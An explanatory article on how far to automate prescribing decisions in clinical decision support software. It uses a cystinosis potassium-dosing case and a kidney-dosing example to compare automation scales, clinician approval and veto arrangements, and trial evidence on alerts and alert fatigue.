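# How much to automate treatment and prescribing decisions in clinical decision support

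## What prescribing involves and where software enters it

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to inform or make decisions about their care. In prescribing, it may only warn a clinician that a dose looks too high, or it may issue the prescription itself. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first computer systems of this kind to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital systems and often confined to academic work. Many hospitals now run decision support inside their electronic prescribing software, where it can check an order while the prescriber is still writing it.

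Medication errors are common enough to make software checks attractive. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, about 66 million of them clinically significant. Medication errors occur in prescribing, dispensing, giving the drug and monitoring its effects, and a tool that catches one kind of error may be useless against another.

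The same article describes a child with cystinosis, a rare inherited disease in which the amino acid cystine builds up inside cells and damages the kidneys first. The child had stage 2 chronic kidney disease, a mild loss of function, and Fanconi syndrome, in which the kidneys fail to reclaim substances the body needs, including potassium. To replace the lost potassium, the child took modified-release potassium chloride, a form that releases the drug slowly. The hospital's prescribing system issued a high-severity alert because the daily dose and the number of doses a day both exceeded the maximum. The alert was correct under the system's rule, but the prescription was also correct for this child.

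### One prescription, step by step

Medical schools often teach prescribing as a sequence. De Vries, Richir and Tichelaar (2012) describe the World Health Organization's six steps: define the patient's problem, specify the objective, choose a standard treatment and verify that it suits this patient, start it, give information and warnings, then monitor and perhaps stop. Pollock, Bazaldua and Dobbie (2007), in *Appropriate Prescribing of Medications*, add two steps, including considering the drug's cost. A finer division is more useful for software, because a program may handle one part of a step well but lack the information that another part requires.

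Establishing the need takes a history, an examination, test results and a list of what the patient already takes (including whether they really take it). In cystinosis the need for potassium is rarely in doubt once someone has recognised the disease. *Long-term outcomes in nephropathic cystinosis* (2025) describes potassium loss as universal in the disease before a kidney transplant. *Failure to Thrive With Severe Hypokalemia Yields Cystinosis Diagnosis* (Sinopoli and Khouri, 2024) describes a 19-month-old girl whose cystinosis was not recognised at first. She had already been diagnosed with unspecified renal tubular acidosis, a disorder of how the kidneys handle acid, and was taking oral electrolytes for it. She came to a clinic with vomiting and diarrhoea, had severely low potassium and went to intensive care. Tests revealed cystinosis only after that. Checking her electrolyte dose against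 her weight would not have revealed that the diagnosis was incomplete.

Laboratory values can also be misleading, and software that starts from the recorded number will carry over any error in it. In *Paediatric treatment of hypokalaemia*, a Scottish hospital guideline on low potassium, Sullivan (2024) warns that a drip running near the sampling site can distort the result and that a finger-prick sample can make potassium look higher than it is.

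The prescriber then chooses a drug, or decides against one. *A competency framework for all prescribers*, the Royal Pharmaceutical Society's 2021 standard for British prescribers, includes considering other illnesses, existing medicines, allergies and whether the patient can swallow the product. Potassium, for example, comes as a liquid or a tablet. BNSSG ICB's *Fluid and electrolyte imbalances*, part of a local NHS list of children's medicines, reserves the modified-release tablet for patients whom other preparations do not suit. It also calls for a specialist's recommendation for long courses. The obvious mistake at this stage is to overlook an allergy, but a prescriber can also mistakenly treat the effect of another drug. Diuretics and the asthma drug salbutamol can both lower potassium, so for some children it may be better to review those drugs.

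Dose and duration depend on weight, age, kidney function, the reason for treatment and the response so far. For a child with depleted potassium, Sullivan gives a dose of 0.5 to 1 millimole (mmol) per kilogram of body weight twice a day, adjusted to the blood level. Patients with cystinosis need far more. Vaisbich, Satiro and colleagues (2018) follow 60 patients with the disease at their clinic in São Paulo, and usually give 5 to 10 mmol per kilogram a day, split into a dose every six or eight hours (*Multidisciplinary approach for patients with nephropathic cystinosis*). A child of 20 kilograms would get 20 to 40 mmol a day on Sullivan's regimen and 100 to 200 on the Brazilian one. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives no dose for its patient, but a system set to the ordinary range would flag both the quantity and the frequency of an order like those in São Paulo.

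Too much potassium can stop the heart, while too little can cause paralysis and abnormal heart rhythms. There is no body of trials from which a programmer could copy the right dose for these children. *Diagnosis and management of cystinosis*, a 2025 systematic review, found only very low-certainty evidence on electrolyte supplements in the disease, from a series of six patients, two of whom took them. Specialists set the dose using their experience and repeated blood tests.

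The next step is to check for interactions and contraindications, which requires a complete list of the patient's drugs, allergies and conditions. According to a figure cited by Sutton and colleagues, up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful combination of drugs. Software has been used most at this step, and the alert in the potassium case appeared here. The alert was reasonable because Sullivan tells prescribers to check that kidney function is normal before giving extra potassium, and this child had chronic kidney disease. But it didn't account for the tubular disorder, the continuing losses in the urine or the specialist team's plan. The Pharmaceutical Journal concludes that the order needed review and a justification, and that it would have been wrong either to accept the alert or to override it automatically.

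The same rule would have raised no alert for an order of 1 or 2 mmol per kilogram a day, though that might have been much too little for a child losing potassium at this rate.

If the prescriber misplaces a decimal point or enters the wrong unit when issuing the order, the prescription can be wrong even though the treatment decision was right. The order must be complete, unambiguous and legally valid, and under the British framework the prescriber accepts personal responsibility for it. The prescriber also needs to record the reason for an unusual dose, because the next person to read the order will probably question the same figure the software flagged.

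That person is often the pharmacist who dispenses the drug. Dispensing requires the right product, strength and patient, and hospitals can add a barcode check at the bedside that compares the drug with the prescription. Sutton and colleagues report good results from such systems, but note that errors still happen when staff work around them. At home, the family gives the drugs. Vaisbich and colleagues ask caregivers to spread electrolyte replacement doses through the day, since giving them all at once can make a child vomit, and to have only one or two people give them.

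Monitoring then shows whether the decision was right. BNSSG ICB's list calls for a review of potassium supplements every two to three days, according to the blood level. The São Paulo clinic sees its patients weekly in the first month, monthly for the next six months and every two months once their blood chemistry has settled. Monitoring fails when nobody takes the sample or nobody acts on the result. Software can help with at least the first problem. Sutton and colleagues describe an intensive care system that prompted nurses to measure blood glucose on schedule and reduced the number of dangerously low readings.

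### First prescriptions, dose changes and renewals

After monitoring, someone has to decide whether to continue the drug, change it or stop it. These later decisions leave less to settle than a first prescription, for which someone has to establish the diagnosis, check for contraindications, and choose the drug and dose. A dose change normally keeps the diagnosis and the drug, and depends on a measurement of how the patient has responded. A renewal keeps the dose as well and supplies more of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The main thing left to establish is whether anything has happened since then to make the prescription wrong.

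For a patient who has been stable on the same tablet for years, usually nothing has changed since the last prescription, so renewals look like the natural place to start automating. The potassium case shows why not all renewals should be treated that way. A bout of diarrhoea can raise the child's requirement within days, but over years, as the kidneys approach failure, Vaisbich and colleagues advise reducing potassium. Renewing the old dose at that stage without a recent blood test could do serious harm, even though the original prescription was correct and had been copied exactly. A renewal is therefore simpler than a first prescription only if the information that could change the decision is up to date and available to the person or software approving it.

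Stopping a drug is a separate decision, and researchers long gave it little attention. Pearson, Moxey and colleagues (2009), in *Do computerised clinical decision support systems for prescribing change practice?*, reviewed 56 studies published between 1990 and 2007. Of these, 38 dealt with starting treatment, 23 with monitoring it (including dose changes) and only three with stopping it. The review has no separate category for renewals, so evidence on dose adjustment from that period cannot be assumed to apply to renewals.

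### Rules, learned models and language models

Most of the software that prescribers have encountered so far follows fixed rules. A developer writes the conditions, and the program checks them against the patient's data and produces an output if they hold. In the potassium case, the rule must have been roughly that if an order for potassium chloride exceeds the maximum daily total or number of doses listed for the patient, the program shows a high-severity alert. The rules usually come from guidelines and protocols. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), a review of such systems in chronic disease, found that developers mostly turned protocols into lists of rules or into decision trees, in which every branch is a condition that a person can read.

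That readability is the main advantage of rules. The same data give the same output each time, and a pharmacist who disagrees with an alert can find out which condition set it off. Rules fail when they leave out a condition that matters, as happened here, or when the program looks for a fact where nobody recorded it. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital system that used the problem list in each patient's record to remind doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen. Among patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% did not have the operation on that list, so the reminder never appeared for them. Rules also go out of date as guidelines change, and they produce so many unimportant warnings that clinicians start to dismiss them all.

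An exception for Fanconi syndrome would help this child this time. But an exception that switched off the limit would also let through a tenfold error in the child's next order, and one that set a higher limit would need a figure that the evidence barely supports. Either exception would also work only if someone had entered the diagnosis in the right field.

With statistical and machine-learning models, a program fits the model to the records of past patients, so nobody has to write the clinical rule. The model then turns a new patient's data into a number, such as the probability of harm or a predicted dose. It could estimate a child's potassium level tomorrow from today's results and orders, and pick up combinations of warning signs that no guideline mentions. These models are weakest for patients unlike those in the training data. The Pharmaceutical Journal warns that tools built on adult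 data may perform poorly in children. Cystinosis is harder still because it affects about one in 100,000 to 200,000 newborns, so an ordinary hospital's records may include no child with it. A model trained on those records could well score the correct dose for such a child as an error. Because the model's logic is often hard to inspect, the prescriber may not be able to tell whether an odd score reflects a real danger or a gap in the data.

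Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are also learned from data, and *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (2024) discusses them as part of AI's move into decision support. They are trained largely to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and they answer questions by generating text one piece at a time. This lets them work with material that a dose rule ignores. Given the specialist's letter, a language model could connect Fanconi syndrome with potassium loss and explain why the dose is so high. It can also talk with a patient about symptoms and side effects.

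But a language model can generate a false statement as fluently as a true one. It may invent a dose, miss a contraindication in the notes, or answer differently when the question is reworded. With the potassium order, the particular danger is that the model will produce a plausible explanation for a typing error. A crude dose limit would at least have stopped that order, which is a reason to keep fixed rules running behind a language model even where the model's assessment of the case seems better.

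### Why the same software may deserve different authority

Suppose the prescribing system could have blocked the order outright. For a child with healthy kidneys and a stomach bug, blocking five times the usual amount of potassium would probably be right, and might save a life. For the child with cystinosis, it would withhold a treatment the child depends on. The program and its rule are the same in both cases, and the order may be too. Because the rule does not use the facts that distinguish the two children, it cannot determine when its block should be final.

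Software can handle much more of some decisions. German hospitals often have to switch newly admitted patients to equivalent drugs from the hospital's own list. Sutton and colleagues report that one in five of these substitutions in Heidelberg had been wrong. The hospital built an algorithm that could handle 91.6% of 202 medication consultations automatically, without an error. Those roughly 185 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of one or two in a hundred, but the result is clearly better than the earlier error rate. The task suited the software because it was narrow. A clinician had already decided that the patient needed the drug, so the algorithm mostly had to match products and strengths.

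Clinicians already accept sharing the steps of a prescription with software. In an example from NHS England's 2023 guide to decision support, the system at Cambridge University Hospitals raises an alert when a patient's observations suggest sepsis. The clinician selects the antibiotic, and the system recommends its dose and frequency. A hospital could divide the steps differently for another drug, or for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Deciding how much to automate therefore means deciding which steps software should carry out, with whose approval, and for which drugs and patients.

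## Levels of automation, from a warning to an issued prescription

Researchers have used numbered scales since the 1970s to describe how people and computers share decisions, at first outside medicine. A number conveniently summarizes how much a hospital hands over to software, but the same number means different things on different scales, and some arrangements that matter in prescribing have no number.

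### Ten levels, applied to a failing kidney

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could control a distant vehicle while a computer did part of the work, especially when the person supervises a partly independent machine instead of steering every movement. Later authors usually quote the levels as worded in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

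The levels are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a hospital patient takes 200 mg of a drug twice a day. The kidneys remove this drug from the blood, so if they slow down, it builds up and can become toxic. This morning's blood test shows a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product the kidneys also clear. For that result, the hospital's dosing table lists half the current dose. (The drug and figures are invented, but the problem is common.) Halving the dose is probably right, but the patient may only be dehydrated and may recover by tomorrow, and if the drug is an antibiotic, too little of it could let a serious infection get worse.

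At level 1 the computer gives no help with the decision. The clinician sees the creatinine result, connects it with the drug and works out a new dose. At level 2 the software lists everything the clinician could do: keep the dose, lower it, lengthen the interval, switch to another drug, stop treatment or repeat the test. Level 3 narrows the list to a few options, such as 100 mg twice a day or 200 mg once a day, and level 4 suggests just one. At all four levels the clinician has to write the order, so if the clinician does nothing, the patient stays on the old dose.

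At level 5 the software carries out its suggestion if the clinician approves. The order for 100 mg is ready, and the clinician can issue it with one click. If the clinician does nothing, the old dose stays in place. At level 6 the software announces the change and then makes it after a fixed time unless someone vetoes it.

From level 7 upwards, the software changes the dose without first telling the clinician. At level 7 it always informs the clinician afterwards, at level 8 only if the clinician asks, and at level 9 only if the software determines that the clinician should know. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without regard to the clinician. A hospital is unlikely to choose level 10 for prescribing, but it can drift into level 8. If notices of dose changes go to an inbox that nobody reads, clinicians will learn of a change only when they look for it, even if the system was designed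 for level 7.

### Approving, vetoing and being informed

Levels 5, 6 and 7 of the scale can look almost the same on a screen, with a message about the new dose and a button beside it. They differ in what happens if nobody presses the button.

If a clinician has to approve a dose reduction, nothing changes until they respond. That protects the patient from a wrong reduction but delays a right one. If the result arrives at midnight and nobody signs until the morning round, the patient may receive another full dose of a drug that is already building up. If the clinician can only veto, the reduction goes ahead unless they object, so it happens on time, but a mistaken one also goes through whenever they miss the message. A clinician who is merely informed can't prevent the change but can correct what happens next.

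People seem to notice the difference between levels of automation. You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, built a home system that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it. Thirty-two people tried three versions. The first recorded an entry only after the user confirmed it, the second recorded it automatically and offered an undo button, and the third recorded it automatically with neither confirmation nor a routine undo. Seventeen people ranked the undo version first, 12 preferred to confirm, and three chose full automation. Ratings of autonomy and control, on a scale of one to five, averaged 3.86 with confirmation, 4.01 with undo and 3.14 with full automation.

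The fully automatic version interrupted people least but scored lowest for safety and satisfaction. Several of the older adults interviewed still liked it, because each confirmation was an extra task for someone with a poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor.

This was a small study of record-keeping with placebos and empty containers, and a log entry can be deleted without harm. But once a nurse has given a drug, cancelling the order only affects the next dose. You and Zhou themselves would require stronger confirmation for dose changes and prescription updates than for routine logging.

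Their undo button also shows that the level of a prescribing system can depend on when the next dose is due. Software may change an order and immediately inform the clinician, which is level 7. If the next dose is due in eight hours, the clinician has that long to reverse the change before it reaches the patient, so the arrangement works much like a veto, which it would not if the dose were due in ten minutes. The scale was not made for actions that take effect in stages, as a prescription does.

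### What a single number hides

The ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. They have little to offer on how the computer obtained its information or what it made of it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages and rate the automation of each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic:

- **Gathering information.** The software collects the creatinine result, the patient's weight and the current prescription, or a person looks them up.
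- **Analysing it.** Someone or something estimates kidney function from those figures and works out that the drug is likely to build up.
- **Deciding.** This is the choice of 100 mg twice a day over the alternatives, including the alternative of waiting for another blood test.
- **Acting.** The new order goes into the record, or a new rate goes into an infusion pump.

Two imaginary hospitals show why this matters. At the first, software checks every creatinine result through the night, estimates kidney function and flags patients who may need lower drug doses. It offers no options, so a pharmacist works out the dose and types the order. At the second, a doctor has to notice the abnormal result and enter it into a calculator, which proposes a dose and sends it to the pump when the doctor approves. The first hospital is at level 1 on the ten-level scale and the second is at level 5, so the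 second looks far more automated.

The ranking should be reversed for a patient whose blood test nobody has looked at, because the first hospital depends on software to find that patient. If a laboratory starts recording creatinine under a new code that the program doesn't recognise, the flags stop, and a pharmacist who relies on them may not look for the patients the program misses. The same fault would do little damage at the second hospital, because a doctor reads the results anyway. A mistake in the second hospital's calculator would matter more, although the doctor could at least question the proposed dose.

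Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The pharmacist who used to scan laboratory results now responds to a list, which is a different job and may call for a different kind of attention.

A single number can also make an approval seem more informed than it was. A doctor who approves 100 mg at level 5 may never have seen the patient's weight used to calculate the dose. If that weight is two years old, or in pounds where the program expects kilograms, the approval step protects the patient only if the screen shows the weight and the doctor thinks to question it.

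It is doubtful that even four ratings can predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept much of fellow researcher Kaber's criticism of the evidence behind such models. They agree that these models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to real ones. A hospital can therefore use the scales to write down what its software is permitted to do, but it would need to observe its own staff to learn whether a tired doctor will catch a wrong dose.

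### Scales made for medicine

Medical researchers have produced shorter scales of their own, and each of them measures something slightly different.

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) used four levels of automation in a study of intensive care. At level 1, AI cannot significantly improve on what people do. At level 2, AI improves people's performance, but people are always needed. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but human input makes the result more reliable. At level 4, AI performs reliably without that input, and people act as troubleshooters. The study's data scientists rated six tasks separately instead of giving AI in intensive care a single rating, and they chose level 4 for monitoring patients but level 2 for prescribing.

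These levels describe who contributes to a good result, but don't specify who gives permission. Suppose the kidney-dosing software prepares an order and waits for a signature. That is level 2 if the clinician's judgement is indispensable, and level 3 if the software would usually be right on its own and the clinician only catches an occasional error. The screen and button are the same in both cases. One of the data scientists moved from level 4 to level 3 for the task of analysing medical data only because they decided that a person making sense of the software's draft could count as "assistance".

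*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels by what a medical language model is permitted to do. At L0 it gives general information, such as what creatinine is. At L1 it organises a patient's data, for instance by extracting the drug list from a discharge letter. At L2 it gives advice about a particular patient, which includes checking a dose against recent laboratory results. At L3 it uses other software to prepare an order and puts it in a queue for a clinician to sign.

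Moving from L2 to L3 changes which errors are possible. At L2 the model can't edit the record, so the clinician has to turn its advice into an order, which takes time and can introduce a copying mistake. L3 removes the copying step but introduces a different error. Ye and colleagues describe models that plan correctly and then send the records system an invalid instruction. For our patient, the model could choose the right dose and still fail to change the order. In the four-stage scheme this is a failure of acting, which a test of the model's medical knowledge would not reveal.

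The scale stops at L3. Ye and colleagues expect that later systems could carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature for each one, but they do not assign these systems a level.

*BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with six levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. Level 0 is no automation. Level 1 covers information and simple alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions. At level 2 the software performs defined tasks under supervision, such as summarising recent laboratory results on request. At level 3 it makes suggestions and some decisions in a limited setting, with a clinician ready to take over. At level 4 it handles most situations within its setting without oversight for long periods, for example by adjusting a dose within set limits. A level 5 system could do everything a clinician can within its scope.

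The most useful idea this scheme borrows from self-driving cars is the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The kidney-dosing software might be limited to one drug, doses between 50 and 200 mg, and adults who are not on dialysis and whose weight was measured this week. It would refer any other case to a clinician. Two level 4 systems could carry very different risks if one has these limits and the other is allowed to adjust any drug for any patient.

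The comparison with driving is weaker for human takeover, because a driver who takes control in time can still avoid a crash, while a clinician who steps in after the patient has swallowed the tablet can only watch for harm and treat it.

Kim and colleagues devised the levels while training language models to point out problems that nobody had asked about, and their scheme ranks software partly by its initiative. This complicates the ranking, because initiative is different from authority. A program that warns, unprompted, that a dose is too high has less power over the patient than one that changes the dose itself, but only when asked.

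The shortest scheme, from *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), has three levels. It was written for medical agents, meaning AI systems that plan several steps and use other software to carry them out, mainly with medical imaging in mind. An "assisted" agent responds to requests, and a clinician confirms every decision. A "cooperative" agent breaks a task into steps and uses tools on its own initiative, but a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. A "fully autonomous" agent runs the whole process and hands over only exceptional cases. Zhu and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2026 and found no system that fully reached the top level.

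The table applies these schemes to the patient with failing kidneys. It leaves out the intensive care scale because that scale cannot be matched to who makes the decision. The other placements follow each scheme's definitions as far as those definitions allow. "None" means that the scheme has no level for the arrangement.

| What the software does | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop it | Ten levels | Language models (L0–L3) | Self-driving model (0–5) | Medical agents (1–3) |
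|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the creatinine result | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; nothing changes without an order | 1 | L1 | 1 | None |
| Warns that the dose is now too high | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; nothing changes without an order | 1 | L2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests one or more new doses | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; nothing changes without an order | 2 to 4 | L2 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
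| Prepares the new order and waits | Clinician, on the software's proposal | Software, after approval | Clinician, by not approving | 5 | L3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Changes the dose in an hour unless someone objects | Software, unless vetoed | Software | Clinician, within the hour | 6 | None | 4 | None |
| Changes the dose at once and informs the clinician | Software | Software | Clinician, for doses not yet given | 7 | None | 4 | 3 |
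| Changes the dose and informs the clinician only on request, or when it sees a reason to | Software | Software | A clinician who happens to find out | 8 or 9 | None | 4 | 3 |
| Changes the dose with no clinician involved | Software | Software | Only someone able to switch the system off | 10 | None | 5 | None |

A warning about a dose is near the bottom of the self-driving scheme but one step from the top of the scale for language models. A hospital therefore learns little from a manufacturer's "level 2" label unless the manufacturer names the scale. Only the ten-level scale has a level specifically for a clinician's veto, even though having an hour to object to a prescription is very different from having to sign it before it is issued.

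### Three arrangements that are hard to place

Hospitals often group related orders so that a doctor can sign them all at once. Suppose the software adds the reduced dose to such a group with the box already ticked. Formally this is level 5, since nothing happens until the doctor signs. But to keep the old dose, the doctor has to find that line and untick it. The doctor is therefore approving the group as a whole but has only a veto over the reduced dose, which must be used before signing.

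Whether a doctor's signature on a pre-ticked order reflects a decision about the dose depends on the screen. It probably does if the reduced dose is one of three lines and the new creatinine result appears next to it, but if the dose is on the twenty-seventh of forty lines, the doctor may never have read it. No scale of automation distinguishes these two cases. Experiments are needed to measure how much pre-ticking changes what clinicians prescribe, but a hospital that wants doctors to actively approve a particular drug can leave its box unticked so that they have to select it themselves.

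An order that takes effect in an hour unless someone objects is level 6 on the ten-level scale, whether the hour falls during a ward round or while the only doctor on duty is in an operating theatre. Level 6 requires only that the clinician has a limited time to veto. It doesn't specify who receives the message, whether a nurse or pharmacist may also object, or what happens if nobody opens it. If nobody reads the message within the hour, the arrangement is level 7 in practice, because the clinician learns of the change only after the software has made it. A large volume of messages has a similar effect, because a doctor who receives 30 in the same hour has only two minutes for each, even with no patients to see.

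The hospital could start the one-hour veto period only when someone opens the message. That would give someone a real chance to veto the new dose, but an unread message would leave the old dose running, as it would at level 5, and for this patient the old dose may be more dangerous. The system's designer has to choose whether an unread message risks starting a wrong new dose or continuing a harmful old one.

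Software that chooses which cases a clinician sees is the hardest arrangement to place on the scale. Suppose it screens 1,000 patients taking the drug and shows a pharmacist the 50 who seem to need a lower dose. The pharmacist reviews all 50 and makes every decision, so the hospital can truthfully describe the system as decision support with a human in charge. But the software has in effect decided to leave the dose alone for the other 950 patients, and nobody has checked. If 1% of them needed a change, nine or ten people would be on the wrong dose without the pharmacist ever seeing their names. The system is at level 1 for the patients on the list but closer to level 9 for everyone else, because at that level the computer determines whether a person is told about a decision.

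The same is true of more ambitious systems that handle routine cases and escalate the rest. Ye and colleagues argue that software should act only when it can keep the risk below a set target, and should otherwise defer to a clinician. They would rather have 99% accuracy on a fifth of the cases than 80% accuracy on four fifths. Out of 1,000 cases, the first system would make two errors and leave 800 cases to clinicians, while the second would make 160 errors and leave 200. That is a strong argument for deferring, provided the software can identify the cases it should hand over. But the software decides which cases those are without anyone's approval, so to know how well it does this, a hospital has to have someone review a sample of the cases that were never escalated.

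## What alerts, recommendations and prepared orders achieve

In most trials of decision support, a clinician still issues every order. The software can then help a patient only if the clinician notices the advice and prescribes differently because of it, and the new prescription works better than the old one would have. Researchers have measured the change in prescribing many times but the effect on patients much less often, and they have usually found that effect small or too uncertain to judge.

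### What the clinician sees, and what refusing costs

An alert usually follows something the clinician has just done. If a doctor orders 200 mg of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, the program compares the dose with the creatinine result and shows a warning. Refusing a simple alert like this takes less effort than accepting it, because the doctor can close it with one click but would otherwise have to cancel the order, work out a lower dose and enter that. A hospital can reverse this by asking for a written reason before an override, or by using a "hard stop", which blocks further orders until the doctor has dealt with the warning. *Barriers to and Facilitators for Acceptance of Comprehensive Clinical Decision Support* (Jones, Banks and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 clinicians who treat injured patients. One trauma doctor said that a hard stop sometimes leads people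 to order something inappropriate just so that they can carry on.

A diagnosis or test result can trigger a recommendation before the clinician has ordered anything. In *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017) give the example of a rule that older patients who start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, need their creatinine and potassium checked within two weeks. The doctor still has to order the test, whether the reminder is a pop-up or an item on a to-do list. The doctor at least has to close a pop-up, but a to-do item can sit there for months.

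A prepared order removes that last step. Clinicians can refuse it as easily as accept it, unless it is already ticked in a long list.

Good advice can also arrive too late for clinicians to act on it easily. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a language model checks the clinician's notes and treatment plan through a tool called AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the clinics first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. The check now runs each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. This approach also needed adjusting because, in testing, closing one urgent alert set off a new check, which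 could produce another urgent alert while the clinician was still typing.

### Small changes in prescribing

Pearson and colleagues reviewed 56 prescribing studies from 1990 to 2007 and found mixed results. They counted a study as a success if the software significantly improved at least half of the study's prescribing outcomes. Software that gave advice before the prescriber had chosen a drug succeeded in 12 of 26 studies, and software that commented on a choice already made succeeded in 7 of 12. Software for patients already on treatment succeeded in 8 of 23, though reminders to order laboratory tests did better, succeeding in 4 of 7. None of the three studies on stopping a drug succeeded.

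Pearson and colleagues suggest that prescribers accept a correction to their own choice more readily than advice on what to choose. That is plausible, but the success rates, 12 of 26 and seven of 12, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. They also don't show how large each improvement was.

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the 68 trials that measured prescribing, the gain was 4.4 points (2.6 to 6.2). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so the software would raise the figure to about 45%,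 leaving more than half without it.

Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Gains were much larger in trials in children and in trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. A hospital installing a new system can't tell from this literature whether to expect a gain of two points or 20.

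Medication errors are a narrower outcome than recommended care. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 randomised trials and found 30% fewer medication errors with electronic systems than with usual care (risk ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.97). Because the results differed so much, Colin and colleagues removed three outlying trials, after which the reduction was 15% (risk ratio 0.85). The paper gives the lower confidence limit for this second estimate as 0.70 in some places and 0.77 in others, and the upper limit as 0.94 throughout. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital because it shows the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall. It runs from 0.66 to 1.09, which means from about a third fewer errors to slightly more.

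Colin and colleagues also report that decision support cut errors by 20%, while electronic alerts cut them by only 3%, a reduction small enough to be chance. This comparison is weak evidence against alerts, because only one of the three alert trials was left after they removed the outliers. The decision support group also included insulin calculators, a barcode system for dispensing and a complete electronic medication system that replaced handwritten charts. The 20% is therefore a poor measure of what advice to a prescriber achieves on its own.

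### From better prescriptions to healthier patients

Thirty of the trials in Kwan and colleagues' analysis also counted how many patients had clinical outcomes such as reaching their target blood pressure, bleeding or dying. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. In the trials that measured blood pressure, diastolic pressure fell by a median of 1 mm Hg and systolic pressure rose by the same amount. In an editorial published with the analysis, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing.

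Earlier trials show a similar gap between improving care and improving patient outcomes. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of trials published up to January 2010, found significant improvements in care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it. Only 11 of the 36 trials that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, and most of those outcomes were surrogate measures, such as laboratory values. Colin and colleagues' final analysis of actual harm from drugs included only two trials. Their combined risk ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.10, so the software may have prevented almost half of the harm or none of it.

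Arithmetic explains some of the gap. Suppose a drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 patients who take it, and a reminder raises prescribing by the 4.4 percentage points that Kwan and colleagues reported. Among 1,000 eligible patients, 44 more would receive the drug and about one would avoid a heart attack. A trial with a few thousand patients would have almost no chance of detecting that benefit, although it could matter across a whole country. Benefits should be easier to detect where the link between prescription and harm is direct, as with a tenfold overdose of potassium. Where the link is indirect or uncertain, Kwan and colleagues doubt that a small gain in recommended care is worth the extra interruptions.

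### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' attention as alerts accumulate, especially alerts that turn out not to matter. Nineteen of the 22 clinicians Jones and colleagues interviewed raised it without being asked, but only 17 of the 122 trials Kwan and colleagues reviewed took account of it.

Medlock and colleagues note that doctors in the Netherlands and elsewhere often override alerts, but it is hard to say how often clinicians use the advice they get. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, put average uptake at 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1). Only 12.4% of the studies that otherwise qualified for their review reported uptake. Low uptake includes more than overridden alerts, because clinicians may never open a tool that requires a click.

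Many overrides are correct, as an override of the potassium alert would have been after a proper review, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. The rate depends heavily on the alert's precision, or the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Precision can be low even when the software is good at telling real problems from false ones.

Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 contain a serious error. An alert system flags 80 of these errors but also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct prescriptions, which adds 495 false alarms. Because errors are so rare, only about one in seven of the 575 alerts concerns a real error, and a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would usually be right.

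Suppose also that clinicians correct half of the errors the alert catches, and that one serious error in ten would have harmed the patient. The 40 corrections then prevent four harms, so clinicians read about 144 alerts to prevent one harm. At 15 seconds each, that takes 36 minutes. This may be an excellent use of time if the harm is cardiac arrest, but clinicians experience the interruptions without seeing the harm that the alerts prevent.

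The table shows what happens if clinicians tire of the alert, or if the hospital narrows it so that it catches 60 of the errors and appears for only 1% of correct prescriptions. All the figures are invented.

| Alert and response | Alerts shown | Errors caught by the alert | Errors corrected | Harms prevented | Alerts read per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad alert, clinicians correct half of the errors it catches | 575 | 80 | 40 | 4 | 144 |
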